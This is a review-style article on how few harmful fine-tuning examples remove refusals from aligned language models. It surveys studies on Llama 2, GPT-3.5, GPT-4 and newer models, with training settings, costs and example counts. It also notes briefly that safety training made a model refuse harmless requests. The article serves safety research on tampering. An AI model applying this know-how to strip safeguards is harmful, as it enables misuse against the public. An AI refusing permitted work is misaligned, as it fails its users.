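# How many harmful examples it takes to remove refusals from an aligned language model

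## Refusal training, fine-tuning and the meaning of a minimum number

Companies such as OpenAI and Meta train their chat models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, to decline harmful requests. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that a short round of further training undoes most of this. They trained models on between ten and a few hundred examples, each pairing a harmful request with a reply that complies with it. Models that had refused nearly all such requests then answered most of them. The training cost from less than a dollar to a few hundred dollars.

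The number of harmful examples needed to remove a model's refusals depends on the model, how researchers fine-tune it, which examples they choose, and how much compliance they count as success.

### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This objective does not reward the model for helping users or for refusing them. An aligned model has had further training to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones.

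*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe for that extra training, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called instruction tuning. Second, the contractors ranked alternative replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much a person would like a reply. Third, the main model replied to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the main model's weights to make higher-scoring replies more likely. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

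Refusals come out of the same machinery once the data include harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model family of that name, goes through the process in detail. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe replies, and then wrote the safe reply that the model ought to give. After a few thousand of these demonstrations Meta's team found that the model was already generalising from them, often with more detailed safe replies than the average annotator wrote, and it switched to preference data. Annotators now picked the safest of several replies, and the team trained a separate safety reward model on their choices. The loss for one comparison was, in its basic form,

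−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the reply that the annotator preferred, y₂ the other reply, r the reward model's score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above its rival. Meta then had the chat model write several replies to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained on it, and in the last round added PPO. The report prints replies to one request for a fraudulent email from two stages of this work: the early version wrote the email and the final version declined. The safety data came to roughly 100,000 samples.

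Later developers have simplified parts of alignment training. Direct preference optimization, for example, learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning and RLHF, and treats harmful fine-tuning as a significant threat to models aligned by any of these methods.

These steps train the model to make refusal a probable reply to certain kinds of request, rather than installing a rule or a list of forbidden topics. As Meta's team added safety data, the model also refused more harmless requests, especially those containing alarming words, as one would expect of a learned tendency. Whoever trains the model next can change the weights that make refusals probable.

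### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples. In the supervised form each example consists of a request and a target reply. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p( aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ )

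Here uᵢ is the user's request in example i, aᵢ is the target reply, and sᵢ is the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. p is the probability the model gives the reply. This probability is a product with one factor per token, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. An aligned model gives a compliant reply to a harmful request a low probability, so the loss is high, and training raises the probability. Only the reply's tokens count toward the loss, as when Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 and set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero. Harmful fine-tuning is therefore the same operation Meta used for its safety demonstrations, but with compliant replies as the targets instead of safe ones.

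The training program processes the examples in batches. For each batch, it uses the gradient to find the direction of change in the weights that would lower the loss fastest, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Each update is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* explains that larger batches mean fewer updates, with less random variation between them. The total number of steps is the number of batches per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

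Studies that use the same number of harmful examples can differ in how many times they update the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 10 examples in batches of 10 for 5 epochs, which makes 5 gradient steps. Their run with 100 examples kept the same settings and so took 50 steps. Because the larger run had ten times as many updates as well as ten times as many different examples, comparing the two runs cannot separate the effects. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also used 100 examples, but with a batch size of 128 the whole set fitted into one batch, so 15 epochs on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 15 steps.

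Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices, and training changes only these small matrices, which typically contain about 1% as many parameters as the model, or fewer. The loss, batches and steps are the same as above.

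### Two kinds of access

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model. They choose the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and even the loss function, and no one else sees the training data. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out formal conditions for a successful defence, calls this the white-box setting.

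OpenAI sells fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a service, without giving customers the weights. This is the black-box setting. A customer uploads a file of examples, OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on it, and the customer can then send requests to the new model. OpenAI can inspect the file and decides which settings the customer can change. When Qi and colleagues worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, customers could change only the number of epochs. OpenAI has since added the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier.

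A vendor can also set a minimum number of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the service accepts no fewer than 10. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) repairs fine-tuned models with a single safe example, except for GPT-4.1, where the service required ten. So when ten examples are reported to be enough in an experiment on an OpenAI model, that number may reflect the service's minimum. This is a guess for the 2023 experiments, since the guide gives only the current rule.

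OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Researchers will then be unable to rerun the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiments, but they will still be able to repeat the Llama 2 ones because that model's weights are published.

### What "minimum" means

Fix a model, a training procedure, a source of harmful examples, a set of harmful test requests and a judge, meaning the person, model or word-matching rule that decides whether a reply counts as compliance. Let C(N) be the expected compliance rate after training on N examples: the share of test requests that the model answers, averaged over the luck of which N examples one draws and how the training run happens to go. Then choose a threshold τ. The minimum number is

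N*(τ) = the smallest N for which C(N) ≥ τ

Earlier work on defences also uses a threshold. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* has the defender set a maximum acceptable level of harmfulness on some measure, and defines the strength of a defence as the number of training steps an attacker needs to exceed that level. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) judge whether an attack succeeds by the same criterion in *Representation Noising*. Both papers count training steps, whereas the definition above counts examples.

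The minimum number can change with any item the definition holds fixed, such as the training procedure. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 harmful examples and scored its replies with a classifier. The average score was 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.47 after fine-tuning at their lowest learning rate. Doubling the learning rate raised it to 0.73, about as high as 10,000 examples gave at the lower rate. With a threshold of 0.6, the minimum would therefore be above 1,000 at the lower rate and at most 1,000 at the higher one.

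The model's training history also matters. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares two versions of a half-billion-parameter model, one aligned directly and one with what the paper calls "prior exposure" earlier in its training. Both initially complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. After 200 harmful examples, the directly aligned version complied with 18.5% and the other with 25.4%, averaged over three runs each. These models are very small, and the gap is modest. Still, both versions complied with well under half of the requests after 200 examples, which is twenty times the number researchers usually quote.

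*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) says Qi and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples can bring over 90% success. Their own table reports 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama 2 at 10 examples, counting only replies to which a GPT-4 judge gave the top score for harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 90% only with 100 examples. The summary overstates the result slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and greatly for Llama 2, and a reader who sees "10 examples, over 90%" cannot tell which model, threshold or judge it refers to.

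The definition includes the word "expected" because results vary between runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly lower after 50 examples (87.0%) than after 10, but on a test of 330 requests that is a difference of six replies, too few to conclude that the extra harmful examples made the model safer. If a threshold falls within the range of results that repeated runs would produce, some runs will land above it and others below.

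### A made-up curve, and what a study can see of it

Suppose a model's true compliance rate after fine-tuning on N harmful examples were C(N) = N / (N + 8). This rule is invented, but the curve has a plausible shape, steep at first and then flatter. Compliance would reach 50% with 8 examples, 80% with 32, and 99% with 792. Claims that eight examples remove refusals and that nearly eight hundred are needed could therefore both describe this curve, because they use different compliance thresholds.

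Suppose a research team that doesn't know the rule trains on 10, 50 and 100 examples. It would observe compliance of about 56%, 86% and 93%.

| Threshold | True minimum | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 10 or fewer |
| 80% | 32 | from 11 to 50 |
| 99% | 792 | more than 100 |

The team does not learn the minimum in any row. At the 50% threshold, its smallest set of ten examples already succeeded, so ten are enough, but perhaps three would have been. At 80%, the minimum lies between a count that failed and a larger count that succeeded. At 99%, the team knows only that its largest set fell short. If the real curve levelled off at 95%, no minimum for 99% would exist, and the team could not tell that case from one in which a larger set would have succeeded.

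The published results give only upper bounds or ranges for the minimum, because few dataset sizes were tested. Qi and colleagues tested only 10, 50 and 100 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already reached the 80% threshold at 10, so its minimum is at most 10. Llama 2 went from 50.0% at 10 examples to 80.3% at 50, so its minimum for 80% is somewhere from 11 to 50. Yang and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 50 examples on the larger Llama 2 model, which answered 93.0% of their test questions at 50, so its minimum for 90% could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

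A team could narrow such a bracket by repeatedly halving it. The range from 11 to 50 contains 40 candidates, so this would take at most six more counts, each tested with a few runs to average out random variation. Yang and colleagues report that a run with 100 examples takes one hour on a single graphics processor, so expense can't have been much of an obstacle. More likely, the researchers left the range wide because they wanted to show that a small number is enough, and an upper bound shows that.

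Only the upper end of a bracket applies beyond the procedure that was tested. If ten examples removed a model's refusals under one procedure, then the best procedure needs ten or fewer. But if ten examples failed, ten might still have been enough with a higher learning rate, more epochs or better-chosen examples. This is why *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls for testing a defence at learning rates from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it. Showing that a model needs at least a certain number of examples requires a search of that sort, which trying three set sizes under one procedure doesn't provide.

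## Experiments on open-weight chat models

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and within months three groups had fine-tuned its chat versions to stop refusing. Two report how many harmful examples they used. The third, which worked on the largest Llama 2 model, reports the cost but not the number of examples.

### From ten examples to two thousand on Llama 2

Qi and colleagues used the same experimental design for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 examples from an existing research collection, after checking by hand that each example was harmful. They then sorted the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid into 11 categories and gathered 30 test requests for each, 330 in total. None of these requests appeared in the training data. They gave GPT-4 each reply and the policy, and it scored the reply's harm from 1 to 5. The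 harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

Their open-weight model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and they updated all its weights. The reply counts in the second column below are calculated from the percentages.

| Harmful examples | Replies scoring 5, out of 330 | Harmfulness rate | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.06 |
| 10 | 165 | 50.0% | 3.58 |
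| 50 | 265 | 80.3% | 4.52 |
| 100 | 264 | 80.0% | 4.54 |

Every training example and test request included the same short system prompt, which stressed obedience to the user. The prompt alone does not explain the change, because the untuned model was also tested with it and gave only one reply with the top harm score. Memorisation does not explain the change either. Ten examples cannot cover eleven categories of request, yet after training on ten, the model gave replies with the top harm score to half the test requests.

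If the mean score over all 330 replies is 3.58 and 165 of them scored 5, the other 165 averaged about 2.2, which suggests a mixture of refusals and weak or partial answers. After 100 examples, the same calculation gives an average of 2.7 for the replies below the top score. The harmfulness rate therefore leaves out some replies in which the model gave some help, though we can't tell how many from the published averages.

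Qi and colleagues' training settings probably made the harmful examples more effective at removing refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless data, they used Meta's recommended learning rate and batch size. For the harmful examples they used a higher learning rate and much smaller batches, changes that their experiments with harmless data linked to a greater loss of safety. They also report only one figure for each set size, without repeating the run on different examples, so the 50.0% may partly reflect which examples they happened to use.

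Yang and colleagues trained a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, on larger sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 question-and-answer pairs written by other language models. They took thirteen question categories from OpenAI's usage policy. They kept three of the more serious ones (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) out of the training data and drew all 200 test questions from those three. The ten training categories ranged from physical harm and fraud to legal, financial and health advice, so some of the "harmful" examples were fairly mild.

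Fine-tuning removed the model's refusals almost completely. The untuned model answered none of the 200 forbidden questions. The violation rate, which is the share of these questions that the model answers, was 93.0% after 50 harmful examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after 500 or 2,000. These are averages over three rounds of sampled replies. A word-matching rule picked out the obvious refusals and people checked the rest, because the models sometimes began by refusing and then answered anyway.

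The model still refused 14 of 200 prompts after training on 50 examples, but only one after training on 100. The larger number of examples may not explain the whole drop, because the team also checked that the answers in the set of 100 were meaningful and corrected their grammar. The paper mentions no such check for the other sets.

Two annotators also rated the replies of the model trained on 100 examples, judging 76% extremely harmful, 18% very harmful, 4% moderately harmful and 2% a little harmful. If Yang and colleagues had counted only the top grade, as Qi and colleagues did, they would have reported 76% instead of 99.5%. The two studies' results at 100 examples therefore differ at least partly because the teams counted different things.

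In both studies, most of the change happened by 50 examples. Below 50, the range that matters most for finding the minimum, the only data point for Llama 2 is Qi and colleagues' run with 10 examples.

### Eight models from five developers

A result on Llama 2 might reflect a weakness in how Meta aligned it. To check, Yang and colleagues trained eight chat models on 100 examples each and asked them all the same 200 questions. The table also lists how much safety data each developer used to align its model, according to Yang and colleagues.

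| Model | Developer | Safety data | Violation rate before | Violation rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 100,000 | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Meta | 100,000 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Falcon 7B | Technology Innovation Institute | unknown | 25.5% | 99.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | 200,000 | 18.0% | 98.0% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | Baichuan | 200,000 | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| InternLM 7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 70,000 | 14.0% | 99.0% |
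| Vicuna 7B | Large Model Systems Organization | 125,000 | 18.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | Large Model Systems Organization | 125,000 | 8.0% | 98.5% |

Before training on the harmful examples, only the two Llama models refused every question. The other six already answered between 8% and 25.5% of them, so the examples had fewer refusals to remove. Still, after training, Llama 2 answered about as many questions as the other models.

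The amount of safety data made no visible difference. Baichuan's models had twice as much as Meta's, yet their rates after training were nearly identical. But this is weak evidence that safety data don't matter, because 100 examples brought every model close to the maximum rate. The highest and lowest rates after training are 1.5 percentage points apart, or three questions in 200. Training on ten examples might have revealed a difference between the models, but Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples only on Llama 2 13B.

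### What the fine-tuned models could still do

Yang and colleagues ran all eight models through six standard tests before and after the harmful training, because a model that answers every harmful request is of limited use if the training has also badly damaged its other abilities. One test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the others covered school mathematics, reasoning, reading, common sense and questions in several languages. Llama 2 13B's average score fell from 55.8 to 55.1. The largest fall in any model's average was one point, for Vicuna 7B, and InternLM's average rose by 2.6 points.

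Some individual scores changed by more than those averages. Baichuan 2 7B lost 6.3 points on common sense and gained 7.9 on reasoning, while Llama 2 13B lost 2.5 points in mathematics. Since the changes go in both directions and follow no obvious pattern, much of this could be noise, but it is too strong to say that the models lost no ability. Llama 2 13B also did worse on a test of truthful answering as the number of harmful examples grew, which would have been a reason to stop at 100 for anyone who wanted a capable model as well as a compliant one.

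The training data were all in English, and each example was a single exchange. The team translated the test questions into Chinese and French with Google Translate and used them to test two of the models trained on 100 examples. Llama 2 13B answered 98.5% of the Chinese questions and 92.5% of the French ones. Baichuan 2 13B answered 88.0% of the Chinese questions and 97.0% of the French ones.

The starting rates for this comparison are less certain. In Yang and colleagues' table, the untuned Llama 2 answered 19.5% of the questions in Chinese and 19.0% in French, but their text gives 19.0% and 17.5% for the original models. The discrepancy is small compared with the rise that followed. If the table is right, Llama 2 already refused less often in Chinese and French than in English, where it answered none of the same questions.

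To test whether the fine-tuned model stayed compliant over several turns, two annotators continued 30 conversations in which its first answer had been unsafe. The second answer was also unsafe in 28 of them. This number fell slightly over the third and fourth turns.

### The 70-billion-parameter model and the cost

Yang and colleagues did not experiment on the largest Llama 2 model because their hardware lacked the memory. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reduced the memory needed by using LoRA and quantisation, which stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The 70-billion-parameter model then fitted on one GPU (the kind of graphics processor used for most AI training).

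They wrote a test of 783 harmful requests in seven categories. The untuned model refused 744 of them, or 95%. The fine-tuned model refused 5, or 0.6%, with no more than two refusals in any category. It also refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in a public set.

If anything, their way of counting refusals understated the drop. For most models they searched for stock phrases, which misses refusals in unusual words. For the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, a person also read every reply to their own test and added the refusals the search had missed. So the 5 is a thorough count, while the 744 may be slightly too low.

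The effect also spread to an eighth category, copyright, which Lermen and colleagues had left out of the training data. Including its 103 requests raises the overall refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies that the model refused about 12 of them. The model was less compliant on copyright than in the other seven categories, even though many of the copyright requests were relatively harmless.

The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original on two tests of ability. It scored 0.63 on MMLU, compared with 0.62 before fine-tuning, and 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 0.82. Lermen and colleagues also removed most refusals from the two smaller Llama 2 chat models and from Mixtral, an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. Mixtral's score fell by less than one percentage point on each test.

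The paper does not say how many examples were used, so it cannot help establish the minimum. Lermen and colleagues withheld the dataset and the exact method to make the work harder to repeat for misuse. They note that Yang and colleagues had achieved similar results with smaller models and "a very small dataset", which hints but does not show that the Lermen dataset was larger. The study does show that refusals in a 70-billion-parameter model can be cheaply reduced to below 1%.

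Generating the training data and renting the GPU cost less than $200 in total. The number of examples can't be inferred from that budget, because at a couple of dollars an hour it would pay for roughly a hundred hours of GPU time, enough to train on thousands of examples.

Yang and colleagues' figure of one GPU-hour for 100 examples leaves out the language models that wrote the examples and the people who checked them. The hour may have been split across the eight processors in their machine, at seven and a half minutes each, since updating every weight of a 13-billion-parameter model ordinarily takes more memory than one of them has. Either way, the computing would have cost a few dollars at ordinary rental prices. Qi and colleagues' run on the 7-billion-parameter model, with ten examples and five gradient steps, must have needed even less computing. For sets this small, most of the expense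 is in preparing the examples.

### Newer models

Developers have had several years since Llama 2 to improve their safety training. The later evidence on example counts is scattered, because most of it comes from papers about something else, such as a defence, which they tested with harmful fine-tuning.

The experiment closest to Qi and colleagues' smallest run is in *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026). It used ordinary LoRA to train two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on ten synthetic harmful examples. Across three public sets of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 then complied with 69.0% to 75.0% of requests, and Gemma 2 with 67.5% to 74.0%. Asif and Amiri say little about the untuned models, but they describe the compliance rates of roughly 1% to 3% achieved with their defence as comparable to those of the original models.

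They also scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5. Between 65.5% and 69.0% of Llama 3.1's replies received the top score, compared with 50.0% for Llama 2 after ten examples in the earlier study. Llama 3.1 looks no harder to change than Llama 2, and perhaps a little easier, but the two studies used different test requests, examples and training methods.

Those harm scores warrant some caution. Asif and Amiri report that Llama 3.1 with their defence complied with 0.9% of the prompts in one test set, but that 21% of its replies to the same set received the top harm score. A refusal shouldn't receive the top score, so the two measures evidently don't track the same thing. The two figures are much closer for the undefended model (70.5% and 67.0%), and only a far larger error would mean that the true figure is low.

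In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, on 64 harmful examples. They ran 30 trials per model with different training settings to find the most harmful result. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a reply complies and is specific and convincing. Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter versions of the two models had scored 0.81 and 0.83 under the same kind of attack, so the larger models were no more resistant.

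A StrongREJECT score of 0.93 reflects both how often the model answered and how well, so it isn't the share of requests answered. A model that answered every request vaguely would score lower, as would one that answered most requests very well and refused the rest. Qi and colleagues report the result of one procedure, whereas Hossain and colleagues report the best of 30 attempts in a search over settings. The second result is therefore a better guide to what a determined person could achieve with 64 examples, but a poor guide to what an average run would do.

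Their main comparison covered 21 smaller models and nine kinds of tampering, not all of which used harmful examples. For every model, at least one attack produced a harm score above 0.74 while taking away no more than a tenth of the model's score on a harder version of MMLU. That limit excluded attacks that badly damage a model's abilities. When they searched for the highest harm score without it, one attack left Qwen3 8B complying with nearly anything but cut its accuracy on the exam from 59% to 18%.

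Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, mixed 100 harmful examples with 4,900 harmless ones and trained for five epochs. The harmful examples also contained phrasing typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. He tested three ordinary chat models and three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek trained the last two models in the table to imitate its own reasoning model, R1.

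| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 81.2% | 34.8% |
| R1-style Llama 8B | 45.4% | 21.7% |
| R1-style Qwen 14B | 39.3% | 28.8% |

The two models that refused most firmly at the start lost three-quarters of their refusals. Qwen2.5 14B kept more than half of its refusals, but it may not be a fair example of an aligned model, because Halloran lists it under the name of Alibaba's base version, not its chat version. The two R1-style models had fewer refusals to lose, since they initially refused fewer than half of the requests.

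None of the six came near the 0.5% refusal rate of Yang and colleagues' model after 100 examples. One possible reason is that harmless examples made up 98% of the training data, although the jailbreak phrasing should have reduced refusals. Because both changes were made at once, the table doesn't show how much 100 harmful examples would have reduced refusals on their own.

These studies support the same order of magnitude for newer models. Ten examples removed most refusals from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and 64 made much larger models highly compliant under well-chosen settings. The main exception is the pair of half-billion-parameter models in *DANGERLENS*, which still refused most harmful requests after 200 examples.

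There is less evidence for the stronger claim that 100 examples remove practically all refusals. The claim rests on Yang and colleagues' 2023 tests of eight models. None of the newer studies repeats their series of tests with 50 to 2,000 examples, and in those that report refusal rates after a known number of examples, the models still refused at least a fifth of harmful requests.

Reinforcement learning can remove nearly all refusals from at least one newer model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes further training of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had put through extensive safety training. The model wrote its own answers to unsafe prompts and was rewarded for those that complied, instead of imitating a fixed set of compliant replies. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning of the settings the model kept its scores on tests such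 as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Because the model didn't learn from a fixed set of replies, the result can't be converted into a number of harmful examples. It does suggest that refusals remained in the newer fine-tuning studies more because of how those teams trained their models than because further training couldn't remove them.

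## Experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. By the end of that year, three groups had used the service to weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both. Their papers are the source of the best-known small example counts: ten for GPT-3.5, and 340 or 15 for GPT-4. The figure of ten is fairly well supported, but 340 was not a minimum, and 15 comes from a test of something other than refusals.

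### What a customer could set and see

In 2023, customers chose only the training examples and the number of epochs. OpenAI set the learning rate and batch size, and customers could not see those values. They also could not see whether OpenAI updated all the model's weights or only a small added part, as LoRA does, or whether it mixed in its own examples.

Nobody outside OpenAI can count the gradient steps in these experiments. Ten examples over five epochs take 5 steps if the service puts all ten in one batch, and 50 if it processes them one at a time. For 100 examples over five epochs, the range is 5 to 500. If OpenAI picked larger batches for larger files, a run with 100 examples may have taken no more steps than a run with ten. On Llama 2, where Qi and colleagues fixed the batch size themselves, the larger run took ten times as many steps.

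The researchers also could not search for the best settings, so their results are what an ordinary customer would have got with OpenAI's defaults.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same training sets as Llama 2 and evaluated it with the same test requests and judge. Before fine-tuning, 6 of the model's 330 replies received the top harm score, a harmfulness rate of 1.8%. The rate was 88.8% (293 replies) after training on 10 harmful examples, 87.0% after 50 and 91.8% after 100.

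Nearly all of the change came with the first ten examples, and the next ninety added only ten more replies. Llama 2 had reached only 50.0% after ten examples. OpenAI may have aligned its model less firmly than Meta did, but a higher learning rate or smaller batches in OpenAI's hidden settings could explain the gap just as well.

The mean harm score rose from 1.13 to 4.75 after fine-tuning on ten examples. If 293 replies scored 5, the other 37 averaged about 2.8, so at least some of those were not outright refusals. Qi and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models kept their abilities on harmless tasks and did slightly better on a few.

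In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) also trained GPT-3.5, using either 10 or 100 harmful examples from a different research collection. They tested it on a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the replies using Qi and colleagues' method. The harmfulness rates were 89.6% and 91.9%, each within a percentage point of the earlier figures, which at first suggests a close replication.

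However, GPT-3.5 had already scored 63.7% on this test without any fine-tuning. Pelrine and colleagues had worded the requests in a way that encouraged the model to answer. In an appendix, they report quite different results for the same test with plainly worded questions.

| Test | Requests | Untuned | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330 | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
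| Pelrine and colleagues, encouraging wording | 520 | 63.7% | 89.6% | not tested | 91.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, plain wording | 520 | 12.7% | 59.4% | not tested | 76.7% |

With plain wording, fine-tuning on ten examples raised the number of harmful replies from 66 to 309, and 100 examples raised it to 399. The extra 90 examples therefore added 90 harmful replies, far more than six or ten. Most of this difference did not show up with the encouraging wording, because a model that already answers nine in ten requests can't answer many more.

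The two groups' results conflict on how many examples GPT-3.5 needs. At a threshold of 80%, the minimum was ten or fewer in Qi and colleagues' test but above 100 in Pelrine and colleagues' plain test, at least for the examples and settings Pelrine's group used. At a threshold of 50%, ten examples were enough in both tests.

Part of the disagreement may come from the system prompt that Qi and colleagues used in both training and testing. The prompt had little effect on its own, but after fine-tuning it may have cued the behavior learned in training. The groups also used different training examples and test requests, and no one has varied these one at a time on GPT-3.5.

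With plain wording, the 211 replies that missed the top score after ten examples averaged just under 2, the score for a warning or some general remarks, so most of them were probably refusals or close to it. After 100 examples, such replies averaged about 2.9, so the model was by then partly complying with many of the requests it did not fully answer.

In both tests, ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer most harmful requests, but it is fair to say that they removed its refusals in only one of the tests.

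### GPT-4

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 fine-tuning before OpenAI made it generally available. They worked with OpenAI in a red-teaming exercise, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They, too, could set only the number of epochs.

Three undergraduate assistants read OpenAI's usage policies and wrote 78 requests that broke them. The team added the 520 public instructions that Pelrine and colleagues later used as a test, for a total of 598 requests, and set aside 59 at random for testing. A version of Llama 2 70B without refusals wrote replies to the other 539. One of the researchers then sorted the replies into those that answered without trying to dissuade the user (fully harmful), those that answered but included some dissuasion (partially harmful), and those that did not answer. The team discarded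 the requests without a harmful answer, which left 340 pairs of requests and replies.

GPT-4 answered 4 of the 59 test requests (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after. One researcher generated the replies, and another graded them without knowing which model each came from. They counted both fully and partially harmful replies as successes.

The four requests that the untuned model answered were mild: tax advice, an article promoting gambling, an email for a multi-level marketing scheme, and an email for payday loans. Zhan and colleagues think three of the four may not break OpenAI's policy. Untuned GPT-4 therefore refused almost every clear violation in the test, and the real change was probably a little larger than the percentages show.

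The test requests came from the same two sources as the training requests, so the 94.9% measures compliance with requests much like those in the training set. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 a harder test, using only categories of harm they had kept out of training. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 requests that were more complex and potentially more dangerous than the rest. The fine-tuned model answered 10 of these when asked directly. It answered the other six only after further conversation designed to make it agreeable, an approach that did not work on the original GPT-4. Sixteen hand-picked requests can't support a reliable percentage, but the results suggest that the fine-tuned GPT-4 would still refuse some requests unlike its training examples.

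GPT-4's other abilities declined only slightly after fine-tuning. Its score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. It lost about two points each on school mathematics and a collection of human entrance and qualification exams, and three on a test of common sense, but gained one on a test of how informative its answers were. Zhan and colleagues describe this as no loss of usefulness, which is slightly generous. Still, the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 82.1% on the common-sense test, compared with 54.9% for untuned GPT-3.5, so training on replies from a weaker model did not reduce GPT-4 to that model's level.

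#### Where the number 340 comes from

Zhan and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning works with "as few as 340 examples". This is the number of pairs that were left after sorting, not a minimum, though the wording gives readers reason to take it as one. If the Llama model had written more usable replies, the number in the abstract would have been higher.

In their appendix, they report training GPT-4 again on random subsets of the 340 pairs, the smallest containing 34. Compliance on the 59 test requests was close to 100% in every case, and they conclude that about 30 examples are enough to remove refusals. They show these results only in a chart. They note that the model trained on the smallest subset gave more partially harmful replies than the others.

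Their scale counts a partially harmful reply as a success. If it had counted only replies without any dissuasion, the success rate at 34 examples would have been lower, and adding more examples would have helped somewhat. On the looser count, GPT-4's minimum is no more than about 34 examples, though the margin of error is wide because the test used only 59 requests. None of the three groups that used the service in 2023 published a result on general refusals for GPT-4 with between zero and 34 openly harmful examples.

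Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Pelrine and colleagues established whether GPT-4, the stronger and more carefully aligned model, needed more examples than GPT-3.5. Zhan and colleagues expected that GPT-4 might resist better, and they present their result as evidence that it did not. But their paper reports no compliance rate for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, although they fine-tuned one and ran the ability tests on it. Pelrine and colleagues tried to train both models on the same harmful sets, which would have answered the question, but OpenAI's filter rejected the sets for GPT-4.

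### The claim about 15 examples

Pelrine and colleagues write in their abstract that training on "as few as 15 harmful examples" can remove GPT-4's core safeguards, which is the smallest number anyone has given for that model. They later compare it with Zhan and colleagues' 340, as though the two numbers measured the same thing.

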